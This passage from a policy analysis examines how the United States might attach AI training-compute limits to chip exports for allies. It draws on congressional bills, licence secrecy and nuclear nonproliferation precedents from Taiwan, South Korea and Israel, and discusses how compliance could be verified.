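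An AI version of the Glenn amendment could require BIS to refuse licences for chip exports to any ally that trained a model above an agreed ceiling. It would be harder to apply than the original, because a training run is less visible than the delivery of a reprocessing plant. A mandatory cutoff would also hurt the American companies that supplied the chips, so Congress would probably include a broad waiver, and allies would expect the president to use it.

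### The secrecy of chip licences

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 keeps licence applications confidential to protect companies' commercial information. The committees responsible for export controls can ask for the applications, but may publish confidential material only if the full committee decides that withholding it would be contrary to the national interest.

In August 2025 the US Congress made some of this reporting automatic through the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act*, which requires an annual report to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. For each application, the report must name the exporter and end user, describe the item, estimate its value, and give the decision and the results of any checks on how the end user is using it. The details stay confidential, apart from overall statistics, and BIS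 must leave out anything that could jeopardise an investigation.

The report covers only buyers that are in arms-embargoed countries and also on BIS's Entity List or its list of military end users. A licence for a data centre in Malaysia, Britain or South Korea would not appear in it. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* points out that the committees could already ask for all the information covered. But they no longer need to know that a licence exists before asking about it. The first report was due in August 2026, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters Should Weigh Impact of New BIS Licensing Transparency Law* (2025). The article also quotes a lawyer who worried that a company would have little remedy if a leaked report harmed its reputation.

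The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced on 19 November that Brian Mast, its Republican chairman, had released data on applications by Nvidia and AMD to sell AI chips to China (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority*, 2026). The companies had asked to ship 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS had approved about 879,000, according to The Standard's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that none of the approved chips had shipped by May and that Nvidia later stopped its H200 shipments to China.

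The release also shows how published licence data can mislead. Four approved buyers, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, were on the Pentagon's list of companies linked to China's military when the committee published the figures. But Eastland and Ford explain in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that only Tencent was formally on the list when BIS approved the licences. The Pentagon had added the other three in February, withdrawn that list, and restored them in June. Congress could similarly publish an awkward condition that an ally had accepted in a chip licence, without the diplomatic background that explained it.

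### Bills to review chip exports

The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review some chip licences before BIS grants them. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the House version, says the bill would apply the process Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. The Commerce Department would send Congress each proposed licence, and Congress would have 30 days to block it by joint resolution. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* lists the countries covered as China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro.

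The US Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April by three Republicans and three Democrats, sets out in more detail what Congress would see. Before approving a licence for a listed country, BIS would have to send two committees the application and the proposed licence, including the number of chips, the buyer and every condition. It would have to do so at least 30 days before approval, or 60 days if the papers arrived in high summer. It would also have to certify, with supporting analysis, that the sale would not help the country's military or leave American buyers short of chips. The certification section gives the committees time to object but does not provide for a vote.

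That version would also have cancelled existing licences for the listed countries and banned selling them chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more. Nvidia's H200, with about the same TPP as the H100, is below that limit, so BIS could eventually have licensed it again. The ban would have covered the more powerful Blackwell chips.

| Measure | Main purpose | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Export control transparency act | Annual confidential report on licences for listed companies | Law since 19 August 2025 |
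| AI OVERWATCH Act | Congressional review of chip sales to China and other listed countries, and a ban on the best chips | Cleared for the final defence bill, not law |
| Chip Security Act | Tracking the location or inventory of exported chips | Cleared for the final defence bill, not law |
| MATCH Act | Stopping allies' chipmaking equipment from reaching China | Cleared for the final defence bill, not law |
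| Remote Access Security Act | Power to license remote use of chips | Passed by the House, not law |
| GAIN AI Act | Giving American buyers first call on AI chips | Dropped from the previous year's defence bill |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. In July the Act's Senate sponsor got it into the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill, WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. The House passed a defence bill without comparable provisions, so negotiators had to decide whether to keep the Senate's.

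Pressure to do so grew in November amid a scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of helping to get restricted chips into China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to include the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts in the defence bill. Congress still had to pass the bill, and negotiators had not released the final text. Eastland says the ban on Blackwell-class chips would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe an updated version as permanent.

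Even if the final text includes the House bill's review procedure, Congress would find it hard to block a licence that the president wanted. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, the Democrats will have at least 259 representatives and 56 senators, so they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The near-unanimous committee vote suggests that they might get enough Republican votes to block a sale to China.

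Lawfare describes the bill as part of a struggle between Congress and the president over who controls export policy. The White House's AI adviser criticised the bill early on. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November the administration had added provisions on overseas data centres to the bill and given technical advice on the MATCH Act, but had endorsed neither.

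The MATCH Act would put the most direct pressure on allies, though its terms are still diversion conditions. It would give American officials a period to negotiate with countries such as the Netherlands and Japan, then require the administration to impose its own controls on their equipment if the talks failed. Negotiators could cite that requirement to The Hague, just as officials after 1977 could cite an automatic aid cutoff. The latest version lets companies such as ASML service restricted machines in China with American permission, which an earlier version would have banned.

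In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman who voted for strict satellite export rules in 1998 opposes all three bills. He says those rules led foreign companies to build satellites without American parts and advertise them that way, and he expects chip buyers to avoid American products too. The satellite case supports his warning about rules that Congress cannot easily relax. But satellite makers could find other suppliers much sooner than a frontier AI developer could today, and he does not say how many chip buyers would switch.

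None of these bills, as reported, would require BIS to tell Congress about a condition limiting an ally's own AI programme. The AI OVERWATCH Act's reviews concern China and a few other adversaries. An official therefore could not cite any of these bills to support a warning that Congress would block chip exports to Japan unless it stopped frontier training.

### The unpublished terms of the Gulf agreements

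Members of Congress have complained that they cannot judge the chip deals with the Gulf states. In May 2025 Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said the planned sales could be dangerous because it was unclear how Saudi Arabia and the UAE would keep the chips from China.

The preliminary agreement with the UAE did not trigger any of the waiting periods in the table, because it was not an EXIM loan, an arms sale or a nuclear agreement. The confidentiality law covers the licences for G42 and HUMAIN. The State Department may have had to report the agreement to Congress under the Case-Zablocki Act, but that law did not give Congress time to stop it. The 2025 transparency law does not apply, because neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia is under an American arms embargo.

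Congress can learn more if committees use their power to request licence files, and the new Democratic majorities have promised to investigate chip exports. Mast's release set a precedent for publishing what the committees find. A Gulf government that made private promises in 2025 about its own AI development could therefore see them published in 2027. That may make future partners reluctant to accept private terms they could not defend at home.

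### Allied parliaments

Canada's government had more freedom than the American one when it attached conditions to its reactor sale to South Korea, because it could sign a nuclear agreement without a vote in Parliament. In December 1974 the energy minister, Donald Macdonald, told the House of Commons about stricter safeguards for nuclear exports, and opposition members questioned the sales to South Korea and Argentina during 1975. Those members could embarrass the government, but they had no equivalent of the 25-day notice that Rees and Stevenson used. Parliament's most searching inquiry came after the sale, when the Public Accounts Committee investigated payments to the agents who had helped sell the reactors.

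South Korea's legislature was no obstacle to Park either. He effectively chose a third of its members, and it ratified the NPT 12 days after he approved doing so. Today's National Assembly is freely elected and can delay an agreement with Washington. In January 2026 Trump said he would raise tariffs on South Korea because the assembly had not yet enacted the November 2025 investment deal. If a limit on Korean AI required a treaty or a new law, an American negotiator would have to persuade the assembly as well as the president.

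Parliaments in Europe have mostly dealt with controls aimed at China. The Dutch trade minister announced the 2023 restrictions on chipmaking equipment in a letter to parliament, which let members question the cost to ASML. In Britain, the government must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and the House of Commons can delay ratification. The government does not have to lay a non-binding memorandum before Parliament, and it used one for its technology partnership with the United States in September 2025.

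No ally has publicly agreed to limit its frontier training at American request, so no allied parliament has had such a condition to examine. A British government could probably accept one in a memorandum without a vote, but a later government could drop it just as easily. Washington would get a more durable promise from a treaty or an act of Parliament, but either would lead to a public debate about why Britain should stop while American companies continued.

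## Checking compliance and keeping the bargain

A partner that accepts a restraint condition can still break it in secret, and then it loses the withheld benefit only if the supplier finds out. If d is the chance of that, the expected loss in the bargaining condition shrinks to:

d × p × (1 − r) × B

In the earlier worked example, the partner could replace 30% of the benefit and faced a 90% chance that the supplier would carry out its threat. Refusing openly would therefore cost it an expected $6.3 billion, more than the $5 billion its programme was worth. If the supplier would detect only 60% of breaches, the expected cost of cheating would be about $3.8 billion, so the partner would do better to sign and cheat.

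### What to check and who can check it

The sites the partner has declared are the easiest to check. Inspectors can count fuel at a reactor or chips in a data centre if the host lets them in. To find undeclared sites, a supplier usually needs intelligence or another clue, such as an unexplained purchase. Other supplier countries can help spot such purchases because their companies receive the orders. Staff and research are the hardest to check, since a few scientists can do a lot of preparatory work with computers and ordinary laboratory equipment.

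An international agency such as the IAEA can look less partisan than the supplier, but it can check only what its agreements give it access to. The supplier's experts can ask about anything the bargain covers, though this causes more resentment. Exporters know what they delivered but may lose a customer if they report it. The partner's regulator has the best access, but it answers to the government being checked.

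### Taiwan's promises, 1973–78

Taiwan began secret work towards nuclear weapons after China's first test in 1964. Its Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER) had a Canadian research reactor of the same model as the one that made the plutonium for India's 1974 test. Burr (2007), in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, uses declassified cables to trace American attempts to stop the programme. In October 1973 American officials learned that Taiwan had approached Belgian and French companies about a reprocessing plant. They sent a team of experts, and the foreign minister, Shen Chang-huan, told the team that his government had "definitely dropped" the idea.

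By the summer of 1976 American embassies were reporting new negotiations, and a senior IAEA inspector had found signs of possible reprocessing work at INER. Ambassador Leonard Unger demanded that no reprocessing take place on Taiwan. On 12 September Taiwan's government promised to "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". Premier Chiang Ching-kuo gave Unger the same assurance in person, and his cabinet announced it publicly. In October Chiang offered to pay for American scientists to live in Taiwan and work anywhere in its nuclear programme.

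Less than four months after the promise, the State Department learned that INER was in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing technology. An American team visited in January 1977 and confirmed Unger's suspicions about the institute. Soon afterwards someone, most likely an IAEA inspector, told an American official that the safeguards did not cover an exit port at the reactor's fuel pond. Used fuel could have left through the port without the IAEA's knowledge, though inspectors had found no sign that any had.

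The 1976 promise had covered only reprocessing. In March 1977 the Carter administration demanded that Taiwan end all work leading to weapons-usable material, suspend the reactor and send its plutonium to the United States. It also demanded that Taiwan avoid any activity that Washington, after consultation, judged useful for a nuclear explosive. Chiang gave way in April. Taiwan ended the Dutch deal, closed a laboratory that could have produced small amounts of plutonium, and stopped the reactor, telling most of INER's staff that the shutdown was routine maintenance. The IAEA installed more cameras and examined the reactor's used fuel, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (1997).

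Even these broad terms left room for argument. In July 1978 another American team became worried about Taiwan's research on separating isotopes with lasers, a possible way to enrich uranium. The State Department's *Follow-up to Nuclear Team Visit* (1978) quotes the secret agreement, which required Taiwan to end "the development of uranium enrichment" capabilities. American officials admitted that some laser work might fall into a grey area and concluded that Taiwan had not deliberately evaded the agreement, but they still asked it to stop all such work, at home and abroad.

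Secretary of State Cyrus Vance wrote to Chiang, by then president, that another case like this would make the United States consider ending nuclear exports. An export licence for Taiwanese power reactors was pending, so the warning concerned something Taiwan wanted soon. In their talking points, the Americans also complained that, after 15 months, INER had not converted a laboratory designed to make plutonium metal. Chiang told Unger that the United States was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", but he gave the assurances within a week.

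### The secret plant and the shutdown of 1988

An intelligence briefing that autumn found no evidence of a current weapons programme, and American experts visited without trouble in May 1979. But Taiwan's reasons for wanting a bomb had grown stronger, because the United States had switched recognition to Beijing in January 1979 and its defence treaty with Taiwan was due to expire. At a defence symposium around that time, a senior Taiwanese official argued for developing nuclear weapons and said "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer".

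In the 1980s Taiwan began building a secret reprocessing plant. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, a summary of a book on the case, says that in 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun ordered the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER) to be able to produce weapons within three to six months, about as long as the military thought it could hold out against a Chinese attack. INER relied on computer simulations and tests with ordinary explosives, and planned no full nuclear test. The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019) also describes an effort to have the materials and skills ready without deciding to build weapons. Inspectors had little to find in such a programme, because it needed no bombs or stockpile until a crisis.

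The United States learned much of this from Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, INER's deputy director. Chang told Cheung in *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons* that he became a CIA informant in 1984. For four years he met a case officer every few months in safehouses around Taipei, confirmed intelligence and photographed documents. The CIA took him and his family to the United States in January 1988. President Chiang died that month, and the Reagan administration pressed his successor, Lee Teng-hui, to end the programme.

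Taiwan stopped building the plant and shut down the research reactor, as the Los Angeles Times' *The World* reported in March 1988. American specialists dismantled the plant and oversaw the removal of heavy water and used fuel. Taiwan had 50 trucks fill the building with concrete to make it unusable. The Institute for Science and International Security says the basic steps took less than a year and removing most of the used fuel took a few years.

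How close Taiwan had come is uncertain. Burr says that it had not yet separated any plutonium, while experts cited by Cheung thought the programme was near completion. The inspections closed one laboratory and forced later work into hiding, but they did not find the new plant in time, so Washington needed an informant. David Albright, a co-author of the book, told Cheung that Chang gave the United States evidence Taiwan could not deny.

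Washington could act on that evidence because, twelve years after the first written promise, it could still withhold reactor fuel and military support that Taiwan depended on. The Institute for Science and International Security concludes that pressure can end a weapons programme even if the country's security problem remains. That conclusion is fair for Taiwan in 1988, but few allies depend so heavily on one supplier.

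### South Korean work after the cancelled contract

South Korea's weapons programme continued for almost a year after the French plant was cancelled. According to a 1978 CIA report reviewed by the Nautilus Institute, Park suspended the programme in December 1976, after American officials warned that it threatened the alliance. The team designing warheads had made little progress, which made stopping easier. Also in 1976, the government created a nuclear fuel institute to take over reprocessing work. In 1977, at American insistence, the government ordered the institute to test used fuel rods but not to reprocess them.

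South Korea resumed missile work in September 1977, eight months after Carter ordered the withdrawal of American nuclear weapons and an army division from the country. In June 1978 the CIA reported no evidence of current work on weapon design, enrichment or reprocessing, but said nuclear researchers thought they should keep the nuclear option open through other activities, including work on high explosives and missiles. Each of these activities had ordinary military uses, so Washington could not easily object to all of them. When the United States opposed the sale of a Lockheed plant for making missile propellant, the Koreans bought the manufacturing technology from a French company instead.

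Some nuclear research also escaped notice for decades. In 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium in 2000, without declaring either experiment. The quantities were far too small for a bomb, but the experiments show how easily a laboratory can keep the relevant skills after its government has given up a plant.

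### The inspections at Dimona

In May 1961, American scientists first visited Israel's Dimona reactor, which Habib and Lord later cited as a warning. State Department records of the visit show that the director, Emanuel Manes Pratt, described Dimona as a research centre that would prepare Israel for nuclear power. The Israelis hid an underground plant for separating plutonium. According to the history website Bunk, the visitors concluded that Dimona lacked the facilities for a weapons programme, including reprocessing.

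President Kennedy sought better access to the reactor, and from April 1963 he demanded inspections twice a year. He warned that American support for Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" without reliable information about the reactor, according to State Department correspondence. Prime Ministers David Ben-Gurion and Levi Eshkol tried to evade the demand, but the visits continued. The team that went on 30 January 1965 reported no "weapons-related activities", according to Haaretz. It also thought budget cuts and low morale were slowing work there.

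The inspectors had reported what Israel let them see. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician, revealed the underground plant. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, Francis Perrin, who had led France's atomic energy commission when it helped Israel, then confirmed that the plant had been part of the original plan.

The United States wanted the inspections partly to reassure Egypt that Israel had no secret bomb programme. With each clean report, it was in effect vouching for a site it had not fully seen. Habib and Lord wrote that the United States eventually abandoned the visits "rather than remain in any way associated with the use of that reactor". If the inspectors had been free to choose the buildings and the dates, they would have had a better chance of finding the plant. Even without that freedom, they could have reported that they had checked only certain rooms, which would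 have given Egypt less false comfort.

### Checking a limit on AI

Even an inspector with full access to a data centre would struggle to tell whether it was training a model or running one, because the two look much alike. Most existing checks on AI chips cover only who has them and where they are.

| Check | Position in December 2026 | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter reports | Required monthly for licence-free shipments to American-owned recipients in the five newly listed countries | How many chips arrived |
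| Data-centre reports | Exporters must find out about large customers from restricted countries; reporting of an ally's own training runs would be a new duty | Who uses the chips, and possibly a suspiciously large job |
| Chip counts | Security and reporting terms apply to G42 and HUMAIN; the Chip Security Act would extend tracking but is not law | A missing chip |
| Location checks | Proposed in the same bill | A chip that has moved |
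| Power use | Malaysia has announced that data centres must disclose it; an AI restraint agreement would have to add it elsewhere | A large undeclared site, but not the type of work |
| Hardware that proves use | A research proposal, which no current licence rule requires | A forbidden training run, if it used the equipped chips |

For a restraint condition, the chips that stay in place matter more than any that go missing. Suppose a partner has 50,000 H100s and has promised to keep every training run below 10²⁶ FLOP. If 5,000 chips went missing, they would need about 585 days to complete a run of that size at 40% of their peak speed. All 50,000 could complete it in 58 days where they are installed, and even a perfect chip count would not reveal the breach.

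A location check would miss that run too. In the simplest version, a trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 500 km of cable away. That could show that a chip was still in Japan and had not gone to China. The check also requires a chip that can sign its reply securely, because otherwise another computer nearby could reply in its place.

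Electricity records would help more with undeclared sites. An H100 can draw 700 watts, and if servers and cooling double that, the 32,500 chips needed to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would use about 46 megawatts. A utility would notice a new customer of that size. But a data centre busy serving customers also uses a lot of power, so the records might not show that the partner was training a model at a site it had declared for serving customers.

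Billing records come closer to showing the run itself. The same 90-day run would take about 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the order would come to $140 million, which few operators could overlook. An agreement could require operators to report any customer who exceeded a set number of hours on closely connected chips. A company might have a legitimate reason for such an order, so a report would justify only questions and perhaps an inspection. A developer could also rent from operators in several countries, so the supplier would need reports from all of them to calculate the total.

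Inspectors would need evidence of the calculations to tell directly whether a run broke the ceiling. Researchers have suggested that chips regularly save a fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if the weights change. The developer would later show inspectors its training records, and they could repeat a small part of the training to check that it produced the recorded fingerprints. If the records accounted for all the chips' working time, the developer would have had no time on those chips for a large hidden run.

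This would take years to introduce. The partner's existing chips lack the feature, and a host with physical access might tamper with new ones. Developers would also want protection for their code and data. In the meantime, a supplier would have to combine billing, power and chip records with visits and intelligence, and accept that this might raise d to 60% but not close to 100%.

Insiders could raise that figure. A large training run needs many engineers, and some of them would know how much compute it used. A partner could agree to protect employees who report a breach to a joint body, so they would not have to choose between silence and exile, as Chang did. But governments seldom invite citizens to report on national programmes to a foreign power, so a partner might allow reports only to a domestic regulator.

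### How bargains weaken with time

The supplier has less leverage after it has delivered the goods, although chips need replacing much sooner than reactors do. Governments also change their minds, as Washington did about its defence treaty with Taiwan. A partner's reasons for wanting a capability may also outlast its promise to forgo it. South Korea remained interested in reprocessing for decades after the plant was cancelled.

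The 1974 nuclear agreement between the United States and South Korea was due to expire in March 2014. South Korea wanted a new agreement to allow enrichment and reprocessing, which its nuclear industry considered critical for a country that both used and exported reactors, but the United States opposed this. The two governments extended the existing agreement for two years to keep it from lapsing and disrupting trade, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2014).

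The new agreement came into force on 25 November 2015 for twenty years (Orta, 2026, *Rethinking the U.S.-South Korea 123 Agreement in a New Strategic Era*). Kim and Hibbs (2015) thought it reflected how much the two countries' nuclear industries had come to depend on each other, but it did not specifically permit the advanced processing South Korea wanted. Seoul could enrich uranium to less than 20% if both governments agreed in writing through a joint commission. The Korea Daily's *South Korea seeks new nuclear deal with U.S* reports that this provision had produced no results in ten years.

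The American position then changed quickly. When South Korea's foreign minister raised the issue again in 2025, the State Department still cited a "longstanding policy to limit the spread of enrichment and reprocessing", according to The Denver Gazette's *South Korea, US agree to discuss nuclear reprocessing, minister says*. That November, in a joint statement with Seoul, Washington supported a process leading to both enrichment and reprocessing, and it also approved South Korean nuclear-powered submarines, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors* (2025). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing* notes that any such work must be consistent with the existing agreement and predicts that Washington will press for limits.

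Seoul set up a task force and left "revision" out of its name so that it could seek a simpler arrangement if one was available, according to The Korea Times (2026). Some analysts wanted progress before the November 2026 American elections, in case the administration lost momentum. At talks in Seoul in 2026, South Korea and the United States agreed to aim for results as soon as possible and to review progress during the year, according to The Standard's *US South Korea discuss nuclear cooperation in security talks*. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea, United States continue security talks* described American consent as still necessary. In July 2026, Orta still wrote of a "careful reconsideration" of the agreement.

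The 1976 restraint has lasted a long time for such a bargain. South Korea still had no national reprocessing plant when Washington changed its position. But the restraint needed renewing, and by then South Korea was a much stronger negotiator. It had become a reactor exporter and could argue that enriching its own fuel would also benefit its American partners. An ally that gives up frontier training today might likewise return to negotiate in ten years with chip factories or customers that the United States needs.

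### Terms that give the partner a reason to keep complying

A supplier can slow this decline by delivering the benefit in stages. If it promises 100,000 chips and ships them all in the first year, it has none left to withhold. If it ships 20,000 a year, it can still withhold 60,000 after the second delivery, but none after the fifth. It could avoid a last delivery by extending the schedule each year the partner complies. With a fab, the supplier could keep something to withhold by providing parts and servicing over time.

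Holding back compensation also discourages cheating. In the example at the start of this section, detection was 60% likely, and the threat to supplies left the partner with an expected loss of only $3.8 billion from cheating. Suppose the supplier also offers $4 billion for compliance and would withhold it in the same circumstances. The expected loss then depends on when it pays:

| Compensation still unpaid | Expected loss from cheating | Compared with a programme worth $5 billion |
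|---|---|---|
| None | $3.8 billion | Cheating pays |
| $2 billion | $4.9 billion | Cheating barely pays |
| $4 billion | $5.9 billion | Compliance pays |

The partner has the opposite worry, that it could stop its programme and then never be paid. A reasonable compromise is to pay in stages, after each inspection, and hold the unpaid part in an account that neither government controls alone.

Both sides will need review dates, because a training ceiling goes out of date quickly. They should also agree in advance what happens if a review fails. If the old limits lapse, the partner can wait for the deadline and demand a better deal, but if they continue indefinitely, the supplier has little reason to update them. The existing terms could instead continue for a fixed period while the governments negotiate, as in the two-year extension of the Korean agreement in 2014.

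Penalties should be lighter for an unclear case than for a serious breach. Vance told Taiwan that one more doubtful research project could end all nuclear exports. Taiwan was dependent enough to take this seriously, but a stronger ally might doubt that Washington would stop a valuable trade over a laboratory experiment. A smaller first penalty would be easier to believe. For example, the supplier could pause the next chip delivery while a joint panel investigates, reduce supplies if the partner refuses access, and end them only if the panel confirms a forbidden run.

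The panel would also need rules for grey areas like Taiwan's laser research and models trained in stages. If a developer trains a model with 6×10²⁵ FLOP and later adds another 6×10²⁵, neither stage exceeds a ceiling of 10²⁶, but the total does. The partner and the supplier should decide before training starts whether to add the stages together.
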